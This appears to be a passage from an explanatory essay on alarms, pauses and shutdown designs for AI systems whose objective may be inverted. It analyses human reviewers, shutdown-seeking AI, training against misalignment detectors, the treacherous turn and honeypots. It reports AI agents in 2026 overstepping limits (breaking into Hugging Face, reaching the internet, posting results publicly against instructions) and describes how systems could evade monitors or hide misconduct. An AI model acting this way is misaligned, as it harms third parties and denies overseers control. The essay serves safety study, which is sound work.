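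A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

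Anthropic was promoting the monitor, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 per cent figures come from different people, and those who reviewed 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Even so, a tripwire that depends on a tired reviewer could lose most of its value. If reviewers recognised only 5 per cent of true alarms, the sensor and reviewer together would catch about 5 per cent of cases, even though the sensor detects 99 per cent.

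The testers and the monitor also tended to miss the same commands. The monitor missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the monitor's. So a person is not automatically the independent second sensor that the arithmetic requires.

People can also notice a warning and carry on. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. An automatic halt would not have depended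 on someone acting on the alert.

### Full stop, pause or backup goal

Developers can make an automatic halt temporary by saving the system's state and blocking all its actions while they investigate. Suppose wrongly ending a run costs $1 million and wrongly pausing it costs $10,000. With a 1 per cent chance of inversion, ending the run is justified only if it would avert a loss of at least $99 million, while a pause is justified if it would avert a loss of at least $990,000.

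Pausing also lets the developers check an alarm with a second, independent sensor before they halt a run. Over the ten million runs in the illustration, they could pause all 10,099 that set off the first sensor and halt only the 108 or so that also set off the second. This works only if the pause suspends everything the system has started, including any programs it left running on other computers.

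The Claude Code monitor has an even less disruptive response to its first alarm. It blocks the command, gives the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. If the monitor blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over, or the program ends if no person is available. Allowing retries is reasonable for an agent that is trying to help but has gone too far, but an inverted agent would use each retry to look for another way to do harm.

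Some systems can't safely stop or pause, because people depend on what they do. Gloor proposes giving such a system layers of goals. If the top goal fails certain safety criteria, a simpler and less ambitious backup goal takes over. For example, an AI that manages a power station might normally try to produce electricity as cheaply as possible, with a backup goal of keeping the temperature steady until engineers arrive.

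According to Gloor, it is difficult to choose safety criteria that people with different values can accept and to make sure that the backup goal takes over at the right time. Inversion adds another difficulty, because if both goals pass through the same faulty line of code, the backup flips too and the AI tries to make the temperature as unsteady as possible. The safety test, like any sensor for a flipped sign, must also be separate from the main goal's score.

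Switching the system to a backup goal can also give it a reason to interfere with the switch. If it expects a higher score under the backup goal, it may fail the safety test on purpose, and if it expects a lower one, it may hide a failure. Shutdown buttons raise a similar difficulty. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent a button press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

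### Systems that want to be shut down

Some philosophers and computer scientists have proposed using this tendency by making shutdown the system's goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes a design in which shutdown is the AI's only final goal, but developers make it hard to reach. For example, they lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and promise the AI access in return for useful work. An AI that can't hack does the work. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so the goal acts as a tripwire for this dangerous ability.

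Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. It could be defined, for instance, as computer use falling below a set level. Shutdown also has a natural end as a goal. An AI told to make 1,000 paperclips might keep gathering resources to make sure it had counted correctly, but an AI that has shut down can't do anything more.

One objection to giving an AI the goal of shutting down is that it might misbehave so that people switch it off. For example, it might produce disturbing pictures of animals when asked for cute ones. Goldstein and Robinson answer that developers would learn from such failures safely, and could respond to misbehaviour by shutting the AI down slowly, so that it would reach shutdown sooner by doing good work. They acknowledge that training might teach the AI to value pressing the shutdown button instead of shutting down, which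 would give it a reason to disable the button and keep pressing it. The AI might also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), keeps the useful task as a secondary goal, which the AI pursues if it can't shut itself down. He places the AI inside two sandboxes, with the shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so any ability that would worry the developers should be enough to get out of it and reach the button. For example, a single visit to a particular website could open it. Conitzer calls the design a type of tripwire that the AI wants to succeed. He shows informally that developers would never build a dangerously capable AI if four things were true:

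1. Before an AI becomes dangerous, it reaches a lower level of ability that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before building a stronger one.
3. That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. Developers might be tempted to break the fourth by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the AI until it does the job they want. People might also come to depend on an AI that eventually reaches the button, so a correct shutdown could do great harm.

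### Flipping the shutdown goal

Both designs respond to ability and aren't meant to detect an inverted objective, so a weak system with an inverted task would never trigger them. More seriously, the error could affect the shutdown goal itself. In the table, the normal scores are 10 for shutting down, 1 for good work and −1 for harmful work.

| What flips | Shutting down | Good work | Harmful work | What the system does |
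|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | −1 | Shuts down if it can, otherwise works well |
| Only the task | 10 | −1 | 1 | Shuts down if it can, otherwise does harm |
| Only the shutdown goal | −10 | 1 | −1 | Works well but resists shutdown |
| The whole objective | −10 | −1 | 1 | Does harm and resists shutdown |

The shutdown goal helps if only the task flips, because a system capable enough to be dangerous shuts itself down first. If the whole objective flips, the shutdown goal makes things worse. An ordinary inverted system would resist shutdown only because it could do no more harm once it was off, but a system with the flipped shutdown goal values avoiding shutdown ten times as much as doing harm. Conitzer's third assumption then fails, because an AI that escapes the inner sandbox stays away from the button. He suggests adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures as a failsafe,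 but a sign flip could make it a new danger.

A related design is meant to make the AI indifferent to the button. Goldstein and Robinson describe a version by Nate Soares and colleagues, in which pressing the button replaces the AI's normal objective with one that values shutdown. A bonus balances the scores so that the AI has no reason to seek or prevent the press. For example, if the AI expects 70 points from its normal objective and 5 from shutting down, it gets a bonus of 65 when someone presses the button. A full inversion would flip the replacement objective too, so after the press the AI would try to keep running.

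In one special case, a sign flip could make a system seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson mention earlier theoretical work that links shutdown-seeking to rewards that are always negative. Suppose a system adds up its rewards over time, earning between 1 and 5 points for every hour of work and nothing while it is off. It prefers to stay on. If a sign flip makes every hour worth between −1 and −5 points, it prefers to be off. Adding 100 to every score didn't help in the earlier table of worlds because it raised every outcome equally. Here, changing the hourly rewards can change the system's preference because being off always earns 0.

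Keeping all rewards positive could therefore give some protection against a flipped reward sign, provided the system has an easy way to switch itself off. If it doesn't, the flipped system will choose the worst work, which now loses the fewest points. Today's chatbots don't collect a running total of rewards while people use them, so the idea doesn't apply to them directly. If a system has been trained with negative rewards to seek shutdown, the same flip would make it try to stay on.

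A halt is more dependable if it works whatever the system is trying to do. Developers can put the sensor, the threshold check and the switch in a program that runs on a separate computer and never uses the reward. That program can then cut off the system's power and network access without the system's cooperation. Developers can test this by reversing the reward of a small model in a sealed test environment. If the reversed model keeps running after the alarm, some part of the halt mechanism still depends on the objective.

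## Systems that learn to avoid the alarm

A mechanism that can halt a system regardless of its objective is still useless if nothing triggers the alarm. A dangerous system may not trigger it because of selection, training or strategy. Selection occurs when developers discard the versions that set off the alarm and keep the rest, including any dangerous ones it missed. Training has this effect when developers penalize the system for triggering the alarm and it learns not to. A system acts strategically when it understands its situation and holds back because it expects someone to be watching. Selection and training can prevent alarms even if the system doesn't know the alarm exists.

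### Discarding and retraining

Suppose a company trains 100 models, of which 10 are bad, and its alarm flags nine of the bad ones and none of the good ones. If the company discards those nine, 91 models remain and one of them (1.1 per cent) is bad.

Now suppose the company instead retrains the nine with a penalty for setting off the alarm, and that this fixes 80 per cent of them but only teaches the other 20 per cent to avoid the alarm. On average, 1.8 of the nine stay bad. With the one the alarm missed at the start, that makes 2.8 bad models out of 100. The company has more good models than if it had discarded the nine (97.2 on average, compared with 90), but a model it picks at random is about two and a half times as likely to be bad.

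Retraining also makes the alarm useless as evidence. Before retraining, silence cut the chance that a model was bad from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Afterwards the alarm is silent for every model, so running it again leaves the chance at 2.8 per cent. Retraining would have to cure about 99 per cent of the nine models to do as well as discarding them. A second alarm could find most of the remaining bad models if the company had kept it out of training and it measured something retraining hadn't changed.

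Experiments have found that training a language model against a monitor can leave the misbehaviour in place while the monitor stops detecting it. The Arbital article *Context disaster* describes a more general version of this failure, in which developers block one expression of a bad tendency but leave the tendency itself, which returns once the system has more options. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suppressed emergent misalignment by penalising a fixed set of features, and it came back in a similar way.

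Repeated selection causes a slower version of the same problem. Suppose the company keeps updating its surviving models, and each update turns one in ten good models bad. The alarm catches nine in ten of these newly bad models, and the company discards them. The ones it misses stay bad and don't trigger the alarm later, so they accumulate. The share of bad models rises from 1.1 per cent to 2.3 per cent after one update, 8.1 per cent after five and 18 per cent after ten, even though the alarm still catches nine in ten new faults.

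The contrast between discarding and retraining comes from a 2025 AI Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, which uses more pessimistic numbers. In its example, only 10 per cent of the models that developers know how to train are aligned. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones, so out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass. If the developers discard every model that fails and start again, the model they end up with has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If they penalise failure during training, the chance probably stays near 10 per cent, assuming, as the post does, that a tiny change is enough to make a misaligned model pass the test without making it aligned.

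The post compares this to two people who each want to give £1 million to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it probably speaks French. Bob uses the same test but puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, so the first passer-by has a reason to look up the translation and can claim the money without speaking French.

These arguments concern an imagined test, and the post concedes that nobody can work out from mathematics alone how training would respond to the penalty. It also concedes that discarding models that fail achieves little if the test is weak. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned.

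Discarding models is also expensive. In the post's main example, only 18 models in 100 pass, so developers would need five or six attempts on average. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, considers training runs that cost $10 billion each and argues that an organisation would be unlikely to throw away more than a few. Arbital warns that if nothing passes, somebody eventually lowers the standard. It compares the approach to generating random code and keeping any program that sorts lists correctly, where the test is sound but nothing passes it.

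### When a penalty is worth its price

The reply also argues that training on a test is sometimes the better choice. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of aligned models divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones.

Training on the test usually lowers this ratio, but it can raise the share of models that are aligned to begin with. In the post's example, discarding gives even odds (9 × 1/9 = 1). If a penalty made the test useless, lowering the ratio to 1, but raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, the odds would be 1.5, which is better than with discarding. With the company's 100 models, discarding is better than retraining, with odds of 90 to 1 in favour of a good model compared with about 35 to 1.

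A penalty might improve the odds this much if it acts early, before a model's values have settled and it is capable enough to fake a pass. A penalty can also backfire if, for example, the test counts the mistakes a model confesses. A dishonest model that confesses nothing would then score better than a mostly good one that admits small errors. If bad models passed more often than good ones for this reason, the developers would do better to ignore the test.

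Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* takes a middle position. Developers who can detect misalignment can use their detectors to study ways of removing it, even by training against the detectors, and this is more useful the more robust the detector is. In the company's case, a detector is robust if a model can rarely evade it while remaining misaligned.

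All these calculations treat each attempt as independent. The reply calls this very unrealistic, since successive runs share most of their methods and often their designers. A sign flip can break the assumption completely. If the shared training code has a stray minus sign, all 100 models are inverted, and a company that discards every model that sets off the alarm will keep only inverted models that the alarm missed. Developers who see repeated alarms should therefore look for a common cause. If the cause is a bug, they can fix the code and start again without training on the alarm, so the alarm will work as well on the new run as it did on the old one.

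If a sign flip reverses the whole reward, including the penalty for setting off the alarm, training rewards the system for setting it off, so the alarm keeps sounding. But if swapped labels reverse everything except that penalty, training produces a system that does harm in whatever ways the alarm doesn't detect.

### The treacherous turn

Strategy is the most disputed of the three routes, because it depends on what a system knows and plans. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical case in which testing could mislead careful people. Driverless cars crash less as their software improves, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. After years of such data, people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A team then tests a much more general AI in a sandbox, where it behaves better as its intelligence grows. When the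 team lets it out, it turns on them. Bostrom argues that the trend can reverse without warning, because a weak AI and a strong one with the same objective may have different reasons for behaving well.

Arbital expresses this in symbols. V measures how good an outcome is for people, and is 0 if the AI is never run. The AI chooses the plan that scores highest on its own objective, U. It has few plans to choose from while it is weak and many once it is strong. The table shows how the developers and the AI expect the chosen plan to affect V.

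| | Developers' expectation while the AI is weak | AI's expectation while it is weak | AI's expectation once it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More options, more problems | V above 0 | V above 0 | V below 0 |
| Treacherous turn | V above 0 | V below 0 | V below 0 |

In Arbital's example, developers build an AI to make people smile. At first it can only do this by working well. Later it finds out that it could also make people smile by giving them heroin. A monitor that looked for deceptive plans while the AI was weak would have found none if the AI had not yet considered heroin, because it had nothing to hide. But if it had already considered heroin and realised that the developers would respond by changing its objective, it would have waited, and its good behaviour in the meantime would have been a pretence.

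For a system that plans ahead with a fully inverted objective, only the second row is realistic. Its U is −V, so it ranks highest the plan it expects to be worst for people. Unless every available plan is beneficial, such a system behaves well only if it expects to do more harm later. The AI that makes people smile is closer to a near miss, and a near miss can behave well without pretending until it has more options.

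### Four premises and their objections

The argument that a planning system would avoid tripwires and honeypots assumes that the system expects them. Claude voiced suspicions during Siren, which suggests that some language models already do. However, a system that expects tests in general may not know what a particular alarm measures. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, note that a confined system need not learn the details of its tripwires. A system also has to think of holding back before it can worry about traps for systems that hold back, so an early honeypot might catch it after the first idea occurs to it and before the second does. A model that has read about both ideas may never go through that stage.

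The system must also tell bait from a real opportunity almost every time. If it mistook one trap in 100 for a real opportunity, and its mistakes were independent, 100 traps would have a 63 per cent chance of catching it. But a system does not need this skill if it refuses everything that might be bait until it is strong enough that getting caught no longer matters, which is how Bostrom describes the treacherous turn. It then has to judge its own strength correctly, because if it overestimated itself, it would fail and give its developers an unmistakable warning.

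Waiting makes sense only for a system that values later gains. Suppose a system values a gain 5 per cent less for each week it has to wait. A gain of 100 points a year away is then worth about 7 points today, so bait worth 8 points now would tempt it. *Superintelligence 13* lists such heavy discounting among Bostrom's control methods, because it makes long plans not worth the immediate risk of detection.

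Bostrom's most developed version, which Danaher quotes in his summary for the IEET, rewards the AI with secret codes that it values above all else. The first code gives it 99 per cent of all the utility it can ever have, and the second gives it 99 per cent of the remainder, which leaves one part in 10,000 for everything after that. Bostrom argues that this AI would always cooperate if it believed that the risk of losing the next code was at least 2 per cent if it defected and below 1 per cent if it cooperated. He doubts that the method is safe, partly because the AI might come to distrust the people who hold the codes, or fear that others will replace them, and take dangerous precautions.

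The method would also backfire on an AI with a fully flipped utility function. Such an AI would want to avoid the codes, and its developers destroy them if it misbehaves, so misbehaving would get it what it wants. Developers also can't set how far into the future a finished language model cares about, so they can't count on it being impatient, even if impatience would help them.

Finally, the system must not need to act early. *Treacherous Turn*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Alignment Forum, describes two thresholds of ability. An agent below the first gains most by trading with others, so it cooperates out of self-interest. An agent below the second can't stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals, so it has a reason to seem friendly. A system below both thresholds may prefer to wait.

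Waiting is also risky for the system, because developers keep retraining and replacing their systems. Suppose each update has a 30 per cent chance of changing the system's objective, and the system needs five more updates before an attempt would be certain to succeed. The objective has only a 17 per cent chance of surviving all five, so acting now is the better option if the estimated chance of immediate success is higher than that.

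Bostrom suggests that an AI may not mind being switched off if it expects the developers to give its successor similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers trust their next design more. This fits well with an inversion caused by an undiscovered bug, because every successor trained with the same code would be inverted too.

*Treacherous Turn* cites a more general objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them. This is plausible for a system with unrelated goals, which would have to learn a second set of values just for show, but much less convincing for an inverted system. To minimize V, an inverted system already needs a model of what raises V, so it can imitate a good system by choosing the best option for people instead of the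 worst.

Another worry is that Bostrom's argument proves too much. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares him with philosophers who defend belief in God by replying that suffering may only seem pointless, because God could have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer that an AI is safe from its appearing safe. Danaher thinks this similarity could either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give people an extra reason to share his fears.

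Passing tests or refusing bait still lowers the probability that a system has a bad objective, but never below the probability that it has one and hides it perfectly. No one has measured what share of systems with bad objectives would hide them this well.

### When a possible trap deters

A system that can't tell bait from a real chance has to weigh the risk. Let q be the probability it gives to a trap, G what it gains if the chance is real, and C what it loses if the chance is a trap. (In the halting rule, C was a cost to the developers, but here it is a loss by the system's own standards.) Acting brings it (1 − q)G − qC on average, and restraint brings it nothing. Restraint therefore pays when qC is at least (1 − q)G, which is the same as

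q ≥ G/(G + C).

| Loss if caught | Probability of a trap that deters the system |
|---|---|
| 99 times the gain | 1% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% |
| Nothing | 100% |

A system that has nothing to lose by being caught will act unless it is certain of a trap. Examples are a system whose developers have told it that they will delete it tomorrow, and Bostrom's AI that expects its successors to share its goals. A system with good long-term prospects has more to lose, so it is easier to deter, even though its patience also helps it hide.

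The number of traps that developers need depends on the same condition. Suppose an agent gets 900 real chances a month to misuse a password and can't distinguish them from planted ones. The developers need 100 traps a month, so that one chance in ten is a trap, to deter a system that would lose nine times what it gains, and 3,600 to deter one that would lose only a quarter of what it gains. The system acts on its own estimate of q, which could be too high or too low. Developers who want to detect a bad objective rather than deter it need that estimate to be below the threshold.

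Some writers hope that even a faint suspicion of being tested would help. The post *we need a lot more rogue agent honeypots* suggests that a superintelligence might never fully rule out that its whole situation is an elaborate honeypot. In Bostrom's "anthropic capture", an AI that suspects it may be living in a simulation similarly behaves in ways it thinks the simulators will reward. But the formula implies that a doubt of 1 in 1,000 stops a system only if it would lose at least 999 times as much as it would gain. The post describes a more modest hope, that the system would show some mercy and leave humanity a small share of the future. That would require the system to give up little, so a small doubt might be enough to persuade it.

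Traps also offer less protection when the system needs to succeed only once. An agent that steals a little every day will eventually steal from a trap, and the developers can then stop it and repair most of the damage. But if a single act would put the system beyond anyone's control, a trap that comes afterwards is useless because no one can act on the result. Suppose the developers mix nine traps with one real opportunity to escape control, in random order, and the system takes the first one it meets. The traps catch it nine times out of ten, but in the remaining case it meets the real opportunity first and escapes.

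Developers therefore have to offer this kind of bait while the system is still weak, and a system that knows it is weak has good reason to doubt any offer of decisive power.

### Would an inverted system hide?

GPT-2 did not hide its flipped reward, but it could only continue a passage of text and had no plans that detection could disrupt. A much more capable system might have such plans.

An inverted system that plans would have an unusually strong reason to avoid detection. Using the table of invented worlds, suppose that the world stays as it is if the system holds back, becomes the system's favourite world if it succeeds, and becomes a flourishing world if the developers detect and correct it. A paperclip maximiser that starts with 2 paperclips would gain 998 if it succeeded and lose 1 if it were detected, so only a 99.9 per cent chance of a trap would deter it. The inverted system scores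 the present world at −10, torment at 100 and flourishing at −100. It would gain 110 or lose 90, so a 55 per cent chance would be enough to deter it. The figures are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. Correcting an inverted system produces what it most wants to prevent, while a paperclip maximiser loses only its chance to make paperclips.

Hiding also conflicts unusually strongly with an inverted system's goal. A paperclip maximiser can help people while it waits without working against its goal. The reversed chatbot in the first section, if its goal were to maximise its flipped scores, would lose 2 points for every helpful reply and nothing for an evasive one. These losses would grow with every day it waited, so it would have an incentive to help no more than it had to. Developers might therefore watch for a model that is persistently less helpful than it could be, even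 when helping takes no effort.

A flipped reward makes it harder for a model to hide its inversion during training. The reward favors bad replies, so a model that wrote good ones to escape notice would score poorly, and training would make those replies rarer. The inversion therefore tends to be visible, as it was with GPT-2. This protection is weaker if the reward is flipped only on a rare subject, or if the model can distinguish the developers' checks from its training prompts. It disappears when training stops, because a finished model no longer loses reward by behaving well. Developers may thus learn more about the reward's sign by reading a few replies during training than by running a long series of tests after release.

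## How developers use alarms and halts

OpenAI's researchers discovered GPT-2's reversed reward only after training had finished. Seven years later, the company has automatic monitors that check its most capable models during training. In the second half of 2026, it paused training twice and held back the release of a model. It did so because AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, mostly in pursuit of a task or a test score, and not because of an inverted objective. These events are therefore better evidence of how quickly developers notice and act on a fault than of whether they would notice a flipped sign.

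### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

The table covers four incidents and one release that OpenAI stopped beforehand.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found out | Who or what noticed | What the developer halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered three companies' systems during misconfigured tests | From April | By 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it | Anthropic, by scanning old test records | External cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training, for several weeks |
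| OpenAI agents gained access to a Medicare portal | June | August | OpenAI | Nothing at the time |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July, then OpenAI, which traced it to its own agents | Many runs of its most capable models, then some training for two weeks |
| An OpenAI model in training reached the internet | 20 September | 20 September | OpenAI | The run, then other training of its most capable models until 1 October |
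| GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its authorised scope in tests | By late September | During the tests | OpenAI's internal tests | The release planned for October |

OpenAI took one to three months to learn of the Medicare access, depending on the exact dates. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack nine days after it began and a week after it ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services.

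A tripwire has to finish halting an agent before the point of no return. Every halt that followed the first three incidents came too late by that standard, because the agents had already done what the halt would have prevented. Those halts were still useful because the damage was limited and the same agents might have attacked someone else, whereas after a catastrophe there would be nothing left to protect.

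Some misconduct went unnoticed for longer. On 16 September OpenAI published six earlier incidents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In one of them, from October 2025, a model that was supposed to cite public data uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. This appears to be the incident involving a question about lakes in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, which says OpenAI discovered it on 25 May 2026. If so, it went unnoticed for about seven months, and the public learned of it nearly four months later. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late.

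Even these figures probably understate the typical delay, because they exclude incidents that nobody has detected yet. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It is not known how much the review has missed.

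OpenAI caught the September incident on the day it happened. By then it had expanded its monitoring and cut its most capable models off from the live internet during training, so any outside contact was a clear violation. One quick detection is weak evidence that these measures are reliable, but it does suggest that a simple threshold is useful. When no contact is allowed, a monitor can raise an alarm at any connection instead of having to judge each one.

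OpenAI restarted the training on 1 October, after the 11-day pause that began in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says it first had teams of its own AI agents look for weaknesses in its research environment. The agents found several, which OpenAI repaired, but no route to the internet that they could easily use without its monitors detecting it.

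### From alarm to pause in an hour

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mainly monitored the training of its most capable models and their use by its own staff. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, and the attack came from a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the broader monitoring system the company introduced afterwards.

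Classifiers first check the model's activations at every *token*, the word or word fragment the model produces at each step. Anything suspicious goes to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any written reasoning and the whole run for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reward-based training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

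OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If everyone meets these targets, a run can continue for up to an hour after the monitor first notices a problem. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the danger grows. In the earlier example, a process moves between 0 and 10, and nobody can stop it once it reaches 8. If it moved every half-hour, it would take two steps in that hour, so the alarm would have to sound at state 5, and 15 per cent of all runs would stop needlessly. With a move every 15 minutes, the alarm would have to sound at state 3, and 42 per cent would stop needlessly.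 With a move every 12 minutes, the developers would have to stop every run at the start.

With a nine-day delay, as in the Hugging Face case, they would have to do the same even if each step took almost two days. A one-hour delay is much better, and would have been short enough to save GPT-2's overnight run. But it is still too long for an agent that makes payments, since one that made a payment every ten seconds would make 360 before the pause.

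Under this rule, reviewers also don't have to weigh probabilities and losses, which the earlier halting rule requires. They only have to decide whether they can rule the danger out, and if they are unsure, the activity stops. This suits rare dangers, because nobody has a good base rate for them. However, the pause still depends on people, who may have grown used to false alarms.

The monitors can also miss actions. On 22 October METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The one-hour limit has no effect on actions that the monitor never receives. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness that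 affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### A model withdrawn and restored

OpenAI had already tried a faster kind of halt on a model designed to work alone for long periods, best known for disproving a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited number of staff used the model, it often kept trying after it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one case, the company told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but it also published them on a public website.

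OpenAI's existing tests were designed for shorter tasks and had not revealed this behaviour. Many safeguards approved or blocked one action at a time, but a long-running model can take a series of actions that each look acceptable and together lead to something its user would never have approved, as with the household robot and the stove.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built new tests from the failures it had seen. The company found that the model tended to forget instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session. When this monitor detects the model getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

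This monitor is a full tripwire, since the session can stop before anyone has read the alert. The halt is easy to reverse, so a false alarm wastes only a little time. The weak point is the user, who wants the task finished and may have little idea what the monitor has detected. Users may dismiss alerts as readily as Claude Code's users approved commands.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The model's behavior varies between replays, so a few replays can't give a precise detection rate.

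One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out. Calling this minor may be reasonable for a research computer that somebody can restart, but for a tripwire against catastrophes, developers should grade a miss by what the action would have done if it had worked, because the next missed action might work.

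OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious evasion of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. Each such adjustment risks more misses, and developers can measure how many only by running further tests.

### Evidence before training continues

Both monitors act after a run has begun. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reward-based training of a leading model. A *safety case*, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries, is a full, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

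The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the first guidelines. OpenAI recommends live monitoring that misses as little as possible, an alert to a person on call and an automatic pause before the run causes harm. The automatic pause would remove the half-hour in which people decide. OpenAI also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, which would help investigations like those that uncovered the summer's incidents.

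Another recommendation is that developers measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop further progress if the rate reaches a set limit. This limit would be a tripwire on the tests themselves. Siren's results suggest that a strict limit would often be hard to meet, because some recent Claude models said they suspected a test in most scenarios.

OpenAI also wants to hide the model's reasoning from the automated graders that determine its reward. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, or CoT, before they act, and monitors can read it for signs of misconduct. Letting graders read it too creates the problem of retraining against an alarm. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, an earlier OpenAI post, explains that if the reward depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write misleading reasoning.

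Suppose a model writes down a plan to cheat on a coding test and then cheats. Penalising the written plan can teach the model to leave it out and still cheat. If the grader examines only the code, it can still penalise the cheating it finds, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may catch what the grader misses. OpenAI accepts penalties for what a model does but wants to keep the reasoning out of the reward, so that the monitor has evidence that training has not shaped directly.

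This separation is easy to break by mistake. OpenAI found that graders had read the reasoning of some recent models during part of training. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's post about the error and mostly agreed with its analysis, which included evidence that the error had not made the models harder to monitor. The error was unintentional, like the flipping of GPT-2's reward, so developers need to check what information affects the reward as carefully as they check its sign.

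### Who decides

At OpenAI, on-call teams can pause a run, and users can restart a paused session. When researchers report an incident, senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before its public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations on safeguards.

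Other companies have had similar arrangements. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes how Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, though Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advises companies to set risk thresholds in advance and to be ready to pause development if the agreed safeguards are not in place, but it leaves the decision to pause to the company.

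A developer bears most of the losses from halting its own system, while other people may bear most of the harm if it keeps running. In the earlier example, a halt was worthwhile at a 1 per cent chance of inversion if the loss it averted was 99 times the loss it caused. If the developer counts only a tenth of the averted loss as its own, it will wait until the chance is about 9 per cent. Competition can raise this threshold further, because a pause also lets rivals get ahead. OpenAI's recent pauses show that companies do sometimes accept these losses, though the pauses followed incidents that had damaged the company's reputation or could have done so.

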